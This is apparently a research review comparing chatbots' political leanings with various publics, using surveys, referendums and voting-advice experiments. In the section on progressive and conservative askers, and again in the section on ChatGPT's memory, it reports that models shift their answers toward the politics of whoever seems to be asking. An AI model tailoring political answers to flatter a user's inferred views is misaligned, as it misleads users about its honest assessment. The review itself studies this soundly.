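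An answer can present both sides and still favour one. With the fringe questions removed, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers still showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5 percent of Claude's. When answers were rated on their overall leaning, 67.4 percent of GPT-5.5's were left of centre, most of them moderately so, while 81.1 percent of Claude's were even-handed. The newspaper's figures therefore exaggerate how one-sided the chatbots are in ordinary use, but ChatGPT still leaned left without the word limit. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose chatbots were being tested, did most of the scoring in the critique, although a human check of 30 answers found no disagreement.

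### Chatbots in the news and in real conversations

The company Forum AI got a different result for Grok. It put more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mostly right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The two tests used different questions and different criteria for bias, so both results for Grok could be correct. Forum AI's finding also covers only the answers it judged biased, so it is a poor guide to a model's average position.

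Aldahoul and colleagues looked for the same differences using real users' questions. They took about 1,000 political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and gave each user's question to five newer models from other companies. Three AI judges then classified the original and new answers as liberal, conservative or neutral, with the source of each answer hidden. For the 883 conversations that all three judges rated, the researchers subtracted the share of conservative answers from the share of liberal answers.

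Most answers from every model were neutral. The liberal lean was 6.3 points for the original ChatGPT answers, 7.1 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 12.5 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 14.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18.0 for Qwen3 32B and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. This lean is much weaker than the one measured with survey questions, probably because in most real questions, users don't ask the chatbot to support or oppose a policy. The judges often disagreed, so small differences between models mean little.

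Grok had the largest share of conservative answers, at 13.4 percent, and only Mistral Large 3 had a smaller share of neutral ones, so Grok's low figure did not come from neutrality. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Grok could therefore look right-wing on a set of questions heavy on foreign affairs and left-wing on one about prisons and inequality.

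### Brazil

Freitas, Borges and Borges (2026), in *Modelos de linguagem e viés político*, compared four models with the Brazilian electorate on 22 questions from the 2022 Brazilian Electoral Study, a national survey that interviewers conduct in people's homes after each presidential election. In September 2025 they asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 3 each question 50 times in Portuguese and averaged each model's answers.

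The largest gaps were on social issues. Brazilians on average opposed abortion and supported religious teaching in schools, while most of the models took more liberal positions. The models mostly supported same-sex marriage and adoption by same-sex couples, while the public's average was close to the middle option, "it depends". On crime, the public was more supportive of lowering the age of criminal responsibility and more opposed to decriminalising drugs than the models were.

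On economic questions, the models and the public were much closer. Both gave answers near "it depends" on privatisation. On redistribution, the models were to the right of Brazilian voters, who were more supportive of two cash-transfer programmes for poor families, Bolsa Família and Auxílio Brasil. ChatGPT and Gemini were the most hesitant about these programmes.

That conclusion needs some care because the two programmes have different political histories. Bolsa Família began under the left-wing president Lula, and Auxílio Brasil replaced it under the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. The models supported Bolsa Família more, which may reflect criticism of Bolsonaro's version, though Freitas and colleagues suggest that it reflects the large body of research in favour of the older programme. The economic comparison also covers only five questions, compared with twelve on social issues and crime.

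A model can also match the public's average opinion without matching its spread. ChatGPT and Gemini often answered "it depends" to questions about crime, so some of their apparent agreement with voters may hide sharp divisions among the public.

Some differences do not fit on a left-right scale. All four models gave answers strongly opposed to a leader who ignores the rules, whereas Brazilians leaned only slightly against one. The models' answers also fully supported letting courts restrain a government that breaks the law, while the public was near the middle. Freitas and colleagues left these questions out of their left-right scores. Counting support for the courts as left-wing would have made the models look further left, even though it is not a measure of their positions on taxes, crime or abortion.

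### Sweden and Denmark

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with writing tasks instead of a questionnaire in the summer before Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech or a letter. Each combination came in three versions: one meant to be neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. Of the 148,302 responses, 146,350 were usable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each text's position from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (in favour). The researchers had not finished checking these ratings against human ones.

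On 97 of the proposals, all six models' average ratings in the neutral version were closer to the positions of the centre-left Social Democrats than to those of any other party in Sweden's eight-party parliament. The average distance was 1.45 to 1.52 points. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the centre-right party of the prime minister. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

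Even without that caveat, the distances would be weak evidence of a political preference. The study gives each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal. A chatbot that always wrote balanced text would score 0, so it would be between 1 and 2 points from every party and closest to the party with the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall in that range, from 1.45 to 1.92. The Social Democrats might be closest partly because they take fewer extreme positions.

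The "neutral" tasks were also not entirely neutral. One asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. No model argued mainly against any of the 107 proposals in this version. Models other than Grok tended to support both introducing a third legal gender (an average of +0.83) and repealing the country's gender recognition law (+0.79), although these proposals point in opposite directions. Their texts supporting stricter migration or crime policies are therefore poor evidence that they lean right on those subjects.

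The differences between models are more informative, because all six received the same tasks. Grok opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing the gender recognition law (+1.92), so it was not just agreeing with whatever the prompt proposed. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It was also more supportive than the others of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers. Grok was clearly to the right of the other chatbots on migration, crime and gender, but a survey would be needed to tell whether it was also to the right of Swedish voters.

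A Danish study described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) combined party comparisons with voting advice. Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the questions from a popular online test that matches voters with candidates. All the models landed in the centre or to its left, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. Brandl said colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands had found similar results.

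The researchers then invented voters by copying real candidates' answers to the test, and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never recommended the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice, even though some of the invented voters presumably had answers copied from those parties' candidates. These three neglected parties are all on the right, but so is Liberal Alliance. A chatbot that is itself left of centre can therefore still send voters to a right-wing party.

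### Japan

*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) examines voting advice during Japan's 2026 general election. The study used 36,300 synthetic voter profiles. The profiles varied by gender and home area, and most included an opinion on one of 12 issues. Five model set-ups from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, recommended a party.

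When the profile contained no political opinion, the models showed no general lean to the left. GPT-4o Mini and two versions of Grok recommended the governing conservative Liberal Democratic Party in 41 to 50 percent of cases. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to name any party more than half the time. A model that often recommends the Liberal Democratic Party may be naming the largest party because it has no information about the voter's politics, so these results do not show that the model's own positions are conservative.

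A voter's opinion on a single issue greatly changed which party the models recommended. If the voter supported amending the constitution, a conservative cause in Japan, the models were 50 to 68 percentage points more likely to recommend the Liberal Democratic Party. If the voter opposed it, they were 37 to 98 points more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, with the largest effects in Grok. Other left-wing parties held the same position on the constitution, but the models rarely recommended them. Gender, the most influential personal characteristic, changed the rate of Liberal Democratic recommendations by at most 7 points.

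Miyazaki and Hall trace the preference for the Communist Party to the web pages that chatbots can reach. The party's website and newspaper are open to everyone, while major Japanese news organisations block AI companies' software from reading their sites. The party's site was among the sources several models cited most often, and the models often treated its newspaper as independent journalism. This explanation is plausible, especially since products from three companies behaved alike, but frequent citation does not prove that the site caused the recommendations.

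Adding posts from the social network X to Grok's search moved its recommendations slightly to the left, mainly by raising the share of Reiwa, a small radical-left party in Japan, by 1.9 points. People in the United States often assume that material from X would move a chatbot to the right. This result is a reason not to predict a chatbot's lean from the politics of the company that owns it.

### The issues on which models are to the right

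The American and Brazilian comparisons agree most on crime. In both countries, most models were less punitive or less supportive of the police than the public was, though the American comparison had a few exceptions, such as Mistral Large. The comparisons differ on the role of government. Almost all the models were to the left of the median American on healthcare and spending, but in Brazil they were close to the public on economic policy and less supportive of cash transfers than the public was.

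Both studies tested GPT-4o. In the American survey it was further left than strong Democrats on government spending, yet it was more hesitant than the average Brazilian about Bolsa Família. These answers don't necessarily contradict each other, since the programmes were different. But they show that a model can be to the left of one country's public and to the right of another's on the same broad subject, partly because the publics are so far apart.

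Grok 3 was slightly to the right of the average strong Republican on gun control when it answered as an American voter, but it supported a firearms ban when Freitas and colleagues asked it about Brazil in Portuguese. The model's own answers changed direction between the two tests, which also differed in country, language and question wording.

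## How much does the result depend on how the model is asked, and by whom?

Any of several differences between the American and Brazilian tests could explain Grok's opposite answers on guns. Other researchers have changed one condition at a time and found that most models lean left on questionnaires under most conditions, but that the size of the lean, and sometimes its direction, depends on the question's format and on who seems to be asking.

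### The Political Compass Test

Much of the early evidence that chatbots lean left comes from the Political Compass Test, the online quiz that Motoki and colleagues used. The study of ChatGPT's rightward drift also used it. The test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four answers to each, none of them neutral. The website combines the answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian, each ranging from −10 to +10.

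The scoring formula is secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the scores. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a single proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, or the social score by 0.47. A model that completely reverses its answers to five economic propositions therefore moves about 5.5 points, more than a quarter of the economic scale.

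A score of zero is not necessarily the average person's position, and random answers also average close to zero. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 36 propositions on which agreeing is the right-wing answer and 20 on which it is the left-wing one. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will therefore look more right-wing than it otherwise would.

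The best-known criticism of the test concerns its multiple-choice format. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed twelve earlier studies, ten of which had pressed models to pick one of the four answers. When they gave the test to ten models without that pressure, even the most compliant model did not choose an answer for about a quarter of the propositions, and three of the four GPT models never chose one. In a sample of these non-answers, 63 percent presented arguments for both sides and only 6 percent were refusals. A forced answer may therefore show a preference that the model would not express in a normal conversation.

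Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its economic score went from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump when the test's website placed them in 2020. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions.

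Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to give their opinions in free text, for example as a blog post, while still taking a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in the multiple-choice version but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and the Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Most of the changes made the answers more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions.

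The experiment shows that the format changes the answers, but it is weak evidence that free text moves models in a particular political direction. The economic result reflects only 4 of the 6 propositions on which GPT-3.5's answers changed, and 7 of 10 for Mistral. Törnberg and Schimmel count 25 social propositions on which agreement is the conservative answer and 10 on which it is the liberal one, so a model that disagreed more often regardless of content would look more libertarian.

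Those models are long out of date, but later work supports much of the criticism. Debevc and colleagues tested eight newer models from Google and Alibaba in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. When scores were averaged over all the combinations, most models were on the libertarian left, so that result does not depend on one choice of wording. But changing only the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, and having a model write out its reasoning before choosing also changed its position. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) likewise found that scores depend on wording and fine-tuning, though possibly not on the technical settings used to generate the answers.

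The newer study also shows why a score near the centre can mislead. The smallest Google model scored close to zero, with about half of its answers pointing left, as random answers would. For the largest, 71 percent of the economic answers pointed left. When the researchers told this larger model to answer as a centrist, its economic answers became milder, but most still leaned left. The share of "strongly" agree or disagree answers fell from 61 to 21 percent, while the share pointing left fell only from 71 to 64 percent.

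### A questionnaire and 48 referendums in Switzerland

Agreeing with a general statement is also different from supporting a particular law. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared the two by giving language models a Swiss election questionnaire and then having some of them vote on real referendums.

The questionnaire came from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with candidates. Sixty-six models answered 67 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage. Each question came with arguments for and against. The answers were "no" (0), "rather no" (25), "rather yes" (75) and "yes" (100), and 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, had answered the same questions before the 2023 election. If d is the difference between a model's answer and a politician's, their agreement on that question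 is

100 × (1 − d²/100²)

If a model answers "rather yes" and a politician answers "no", d = 75 and their agreement is about 44. Barmettler averaged these scores across questions and the members of each party.

The models' answers generally agreed most with the two left-wing parties, the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. All 66 models were in a narrow band to the left of parliament's average position, and Chinese and Western models did not differ noticeably. The models were significantly to the left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not on security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and the media.

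Nine leading models were then asked to vote on 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model read the short German-language summary from the government's voter booklet and had to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time, which left eight models. Their answers were now compared with each party's official voting recommendation.

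In the referendums, agreement peaked in the centre instead of on the left. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with The Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points less in the referendums. Barmettler also ordered the six main parties from left to right and correlated that order with each model's agreement. A correlation of −1 would mean that agreement fell steadily toward the right. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 in the referendums, and the correlation rose for all eight models. None of the eight referendum correlations was statistically significant on its own, so the result supports calling the models' votes centrist, but not right-wing.

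A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position in the referendums either. The correlation was −0.25 across eight models, which is too few to rule out a connection.

The models also differed in how often they voted with the Swiss majority. GPT-5.4 matched it in 47 of 48 referendums (97.9 percent), while Grok 4.20 matched it in 29 (60.4 percent). This measure does not account for the size of the majority, so a model gets the same credit for matching a 51 percent result as an 80 percent one.

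The referendum results may also have been in GPT-5.4's training data. Barmettler checked for this by comparing referendums held before and after a model's release. Command A's answers matched the result in 80 percent of the earlier referendums and 75 percent of the later ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 75 and 62.5 percent. Each model had only eight later referendums, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and they reveal little about GPT-5.4.

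Memory could also have contributed to the centrist result. Barmettler argues that it could not, because knowing who won does not determine which party a model agrees with. But a model that repeated the results would agree most with the party most often on the winning side, which is more likely to be a centre party than one at either end. The two tests also covered different policies, so part of the change might come from which issues reached a vote.

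### A preference for existing policy

Two of the eight models voted No almost regardless of the proposal. Grok voted Yes in 3 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 8. Grok voted No on 91 percent of the proposals where Yes was the progressive answer and on 94 percent of those where Yes was the conservative answer. For Mistral Large, the figures were 78 and 88 percent.

A habit of voting No can look like a political lean when one side proposes more changes than the other. Suppose a country votes on 20 proposals. The left-wing party recommends Yes on 14 and the right-wing party on 8. A chatbot that always votes No, regardless of content, agrees with the left-wing party 6 times and the right-wing party 12 times, so it looks right-wing. If the proposals were instead a right-wing government's cuts to long-established welfare programmes, the same chatbot would look left-wing.

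According to Barmettler, left-wing parties in Switzerland recommend change more often, so automatic No-voting would help explain why agreement with them fell. But it can't be the whole reason for the move to the centre, because the other six models voted Yes 45 to 65 percent of the time in the main version.

*Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, reports an experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada that tested the preference for existing policy more directly. Each policy dilemma had two versions, one in which the plan was new and one in which it was already in place. In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot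 advises against the pause. When the pause is already the policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots advised going ahead about 70 percent of the time if the plan already existed and about 34 percent if it was new, as the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) also reports. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered. Someone who used only one version of the turbine question would conclude that the chatbot favoured protecting birds or the opposite, depending on the version. The dilemmas all involved climate trade-offs, so the effect may be smaller or larger for questions about taxes or immigration.

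Some models may also be biased toward answering "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes tests of moral dilemmas in which models favoured inaction, but also leaned toward "no" when an equivalent question made "yes" the better answer. A Swiss referendum can't separate the two tendencies, because a No vote normally leaves the law as it is. In the Waterloo experiment, models mostly said yes to plans already in place, so a bias toward "no" can't explain that result.

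In the Swedish study, by contrast, asking for speeches and essays seemed to elicit support for the proposals. The same chatbot could therefore appear to favor change in one study and oppose it in another.

### Answers to a progressive and to a conservative

Survey researchers have long known that people adjust their answers to the person interviewing them. Törnberg and Schimmel tested whether language models do something similar. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They used the Wasserstein distance to check whether each answer was closer to the Democrats' answers or the Republicans'. Then they asked the questions again, this time after an introductory sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

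In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, the models also had to name the answer the person asking wanted to hear. The table shows both results, with the range across the six models in the first column and their average in the second.

| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats | Model expects the person to want the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 70–77% | 75% |
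| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When a conservative asked, every model's answers were closer to the Republicans' on most questions. On the Political Compass, five of the six models moved from the left of the midpoint to the right, while GPT-4o stayed on the left. When a progressive asked, the answers moved left only about an eighth as far as they had moved right for a conservative.

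Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard test partly measures sycophancy toward whoever the model infers is asking. When asked to describe that person, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94 percent of their replies, often because of the multiple-choice format. Telling them that an academic was asking made little difference, which fits the idea that they had already inferred it.

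There is strong evidence that models adapt to a stated identity, but weaker evidence that their default answers reflect a guess about the user. Models that start on the left have more room to move right than left, so the unequal shifts would appear even without such a guess. A model's prediction that the user wants the Democratic answer might also just reflect the answer the model would give anyway. And "As a conservative Republican" could work partly as an instruction to write a conservative answer, although Törnberg and Schimmel think this explains only part of the effect.

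A smaller check suggests that the left lean does not depend on a researcher asking the questions. On the 30 most partisan questions, the answers barely changed when the user claimed to be a student doing civics homework. They moved right by only 0.03 to 0.04 on the distance scale for an "ordinary American" or a retiree, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. So users who reveal nothing about their politics would probably get left-leaning answers to these questions too.

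### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

Most people don't state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot may remember clues to it from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton University group, measured the effect of these clues with 160 American ChatGPT users in five states just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Its *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results.

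Each participant's own account sent the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates, the Trump administration, voting advice and local election news. Two AI judges rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory.

ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers subtracted this variation to measure the effect of memory. For example, if two answers with the same memory setting differ by 0.5 points on average, and two with different settings differ by 0.6, the effect of memory is 0.1 points. The actual effect was 0.12 standard deviations, which is also roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations.

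Those averages are small, but some individual answers changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a voting-advice answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended voting for the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of the 576 voting-advice answers made an outright recommendation like that. Most of the difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

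The effect is much smaller than the reversal Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies measured different things. The Princeton group mostly asked for election information, while Törnberg and Schimmel asked for the model's view. A user's chat history may also contain few clues about their party. With memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to the user's name and approximate location, so comparing answers with memory on and off may understate personalisation.

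Neither study measured whether the answers changed anyone's opinion, so they leave open whether sycophancy affects a whole country's politics. They show that one test account can't represent what every user receives, because ChatGPT can give a conservative and a progressive answers with different slants to the same question on the same day.

### Language and refusals

The language of the question changes some models' answers much more than others'. In the Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 97.9 percent of the proposals, compared with 50 percent for Mistral Large. Mistral Large voted Yes on 17 percent of the proposals in German and on 82 percent of those it answered in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. These differences did not match the real voting differences between German-speaking and French-speaking cantons,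 so Barmettler attributes them to how the models process each language.

Other researchers have found that the language of the question has little effect. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) describes a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five western European languages. Answers differed significantly between languages on only a few policy issues. The study kept only the six of fifteen models that passed a consistency test, which may be why its results were so stable.

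How often a model refuses also depends on the language and length of the prompt. Gemini refused 98 percent of the short German referendum questions, 54 percent of the short Romansh ones, and only 13 percent of the German ones that came with the full booklet. Grok, by contrast, refused more often when the German and French texts were longer. A study that drops refusals therefore measures a different selection of questions for each model and language. On the Swiss questionnaire, Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, so the finding that all 66 models lean left applies only to models that usually answer.

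### Whether comparisons between models hold up

A common reply to these criticisms is that models can still be compared reliably even if their individual positions are unreliable. If a change of wording moves every model by a similar amount, the model furthest to the left is still furthest to the left. Barmettler cites a study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2 percent. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass on related grounds, citing Rozado's earlier finding that models lean in the same direction on different political tests.

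The 2024 experiment that criticised the test offers some support for this reply. With the two wordings that produced the most different results for each model, GPT-3.5 had economic scores of −1.5 and −3.2, while Mistral had −3.6 and −6.0. Both of Mistral's scores were further left than either of GPT-3.5's. But the models' social scores overlapped, so which one looked more libertarian depended on the wording.

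Language can also change the order of the models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten possible pairs of models, four or five changed order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. Some of the pairs were nearly tied, so a small shift was enough to reverse them. With new translations, the general pattern held, but individual shifts changed in size and sometimes in direction.

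The identity of the person asking can reverse which of two models is further left. On a version of the Political Compass scored from −2 (left) to +2 (right), DeepSeek-R1 was slightly to the left of GPT-4o by default, at −1.26 compared with −1.12. When a conservative Republican asked, DeepSeek-R1 moved to +0.73 and GPT-4o only to −0.50. A ranking based on the default question would therefore mislead a conservative user about which model is further left.

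## Which population should a model be compared with?

A chatbot used all over the world serves many populations, and their opinions differ. The same chatbot can be to the left of one population and to the right of another, so the result depends on which one a researcher compares it with, even if the measurement of the chatbot's own position is perfectly reliable.

### One chatbot and six populations

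Suppose a chatbot always answers at −0.2 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). It operates in an invented country, Northland, where half the adults are under 50. The younger half have an average position of −0.6, and the older half +0.6. Younger people are more likely to use the chatbot, and especially to ask it about politics, but less likely to vote. Within each age group, users and voters have the same average opinion as everyone else. The chatbot also operates in Southland, which has three times as many adults, whose average position is −0.7.

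| Reference population | Share under 50 | Average position | Where the chatbot stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults in Northland | 50% | 0.00 | 0.20 to the left |
| Voters in Northland | 40% | +0.12 | 0.32 to the left |
| The chatbot's users in Northland | 67% | −0.20 | Level |
| Northland users who ask it about politics | 75% | −0.30 | 0.10 to the right |
| All adults in Southland | | −0.70 | 0.50 to the right |
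| All adults in both countries | | −0.53 | 0.33 to the right |

A Northland newspaper could correctly report that the chatbot is to the left of the public, and a Southland newspaper could correctly report that it is to the right. The company could also correctly reply that its average Northland user has exactly the same position as the chatbot.

### The case for and against each population

All adults are the natural choice for a claim about public opinion. The law applies to all of them, pollsters survey them regularly, and the group doesn't depend on who likes the product. But about half of American adults don't use chatbots, so comparing a model with all adults is a poor guide to how its answers compare with its users' views.

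For a claim about elections, voters are a more relevant comparison than all adults, but they are harder to identify. Registration lists include many people who won't vote, some people tell pollsters they voted when they didn't, and nobody knows before election day who will turn out. Voters also tend to be older than the adult population, while chatbot users are younger, so voters resemble chatbot users less than all adults do.

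A chatbot could be compared with its own users, since they are the people its answers can influence directly, and a company might reasonably want to suit its customers. But this comparison is circular as a test of political balance, because a chatbot's positions can affect who uses it. A chatbot that took extreme positions and drove away everyone who disagreed would still match its remaining users.

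The gap between a model and its users can also change while the model's answers stay the same. In survey tables from Pew Research Center (2026), 33 percent of American adults had ever used a chatbot in August 2024, and 49 percent said they used one in February 2026. The wording of the question changed in between, but the group clearly grew, and newcomers may have different politics from early users. Some people also use chatbots far more than others. Among users, a third used them at least several times a day, and 31 percent used them less than several times a week. A researcher who samples conversations instead of people will mostly measure the heavy users.

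Users who ask about politics are the closest match to the people who read a model's political answers. But it is unclear who belongs in this group. Someone who asks whether a rent increase is legal may get an answer about rent control without thinking of the question as political.

Speakers of a language are a plausible reference population because the language of a question may be a chatbot's only clue to where the user lives. But most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil, so people in Portugal would learn little about their own country from a comparison between a chatbot's answers in Portuguese and the views of all Portuguese speakers. A researcher would also have to combine several national surveys and decide how much weight to give each country.

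That decision matters even more for a comparison with the whole world. In the invented example, the combined public is at −0.53 if every adult counts equally, but at −0.35 if the two countries count equally. Many policy questions also make no sense outside one country. A global comparison therefore suits broad values, such as attitudes to democracy, better than it suits a particular health programme or tax.

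A model should be compared with all adults if the claim is about public opinion, with voters if it is about an election, and with politically curious users if it is about direct influence. A gap found with one group may not exist with another.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The Algorithms+Elections Project points out that estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8 to 40 percent. The low figure comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, reported by Van Green in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026). The high figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic organisation, and the Carter Center, which monitors elections.

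Two other polls fall in between. Labow presented one, by AP-NORC (a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) presents the other, by the polling firm Change Research.

| Poll | Group | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2026 | Adults | Using a chatbot to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
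| Change Research, May 2026 | Registered voters | Planning to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | Adults | Having used AI, or planning to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| National Conference on Citizenship and Carter Center | Adults | Having used AI for election-related information | 40% |

Differences in what the polls counted probably explain much of the range. Pew asked what people were doing at the time, while AP-NORC included plans. "AI" is also a broader term than "chatbots", since it can cover the summaries above search results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 60 percent of American adults read those summaries, while 49 percent use chatbots. Some of them may not count reading the summaries as using AI. The newsletter article *voters are using ai to fact check* argues that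 they will think they just used Google.

The answer options also affect how many people are counted as getting news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 2 percent of adults got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely, or 25 percent in total. When Pew asked chatbot users a yes-or-no question about news in February 2026, only 13 percent of all adults said yes. The share is unlikely to have halved while chatbots were becoming more popular. Some people who seldom get news from chatbots may have answered "no" because "rarely" wasn't an option.

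The figure is also higher when the question covers a broader subject. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, asked about using chatbots to keep informed about politics in general. Among people aged 30 to 49, 47 percent said they never did this, so about half did it at least occasionally.

Of these figures, Pew's 8 percent best measures deliberate use of chatbots during the election campaign. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of that group looked for candidates' positions and 71 percent checked things they had heard or read. Only 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

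### How users differ from the public

American chatbot users are younger and richer than the public. Gottfried and colleagues report that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and over. Use is also higher among upper-income adults (66 percent) than lower-income adults (41 percent). Because income and education tend to go together, users are probably also more educated than average.

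Republicans and Democrats, however, use chatbots at nearly the same rate, 49 and 50 percent, counting independents who lean toward each party. Democrats lead Republicans by 3 points among all adults in Pew's survey (49 to 46 percent), and these rates of use imply a lead of about 4 points among chatbot users. Comparing a model with chatbot users instead of all adults should therefore barely change its gap on a scale that mainly separates the two parties. The choice could matter more for issues that divide young and old people within a party.

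People who ask chatbots about elections are younger still. In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of older adults. If 53 percent of adults are under 50, they make up about three-quarters of those who use chatbots this way. Change Research also found that young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to plan to ask chatbots about politics. Both groups have tended to favour Democrats, so people who ask political questions may be somewhat to the left of chatbot users in general. A left-leaning model would then be closer to them than to the public.

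Each product also has its own users. In February 2026, 44 percent of adults used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. Grok's users could be well to the right of ChatGPT's even though supporters of each party use chatbots at almost the same rate overall. Showing that Grok's political position matches that of its own users would require surveying them.

### What survey weighting can and cannot correct

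A survey's raw answers rarely represent the population. Pew's October survey included extra Asian adults and people aged 18 to 29 so that it had enough of them to analyse separately. Pew then gave their answers less weight, so that each group's share of the results matched its share of the population.

Leaving out weighting can reverse the measured gap between a model and the public. Suppose half of a country's adults are under 50, but 70 percent of a survey's respondents are. Adults under 50 average −0.4 and older adults average +0.4. The raw average is 0.7 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 0.4 = −0.16, while the weighted average is 0. A model at −0.10 is therefore to the right of the raw sample but to the left of the public.

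Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the pollster has measured. In Pew's October survey, 88 percent of the selected panel members responded, but the cumulative response rate was 3 percent because many people had declined to join the panel or had left it. If people who join panels are more interested in politics than others of the same age, education and party, the usual weights won't remove the difference.

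Estimates are also less precise for small groups. The margin of error was 1.5 percentage points for all adults but 5.7 points for the 427 people who used chatbots for election information, so a 5-point gap between a model and this group could be due to chance.

### Parliaments and party programmes as stand-ins

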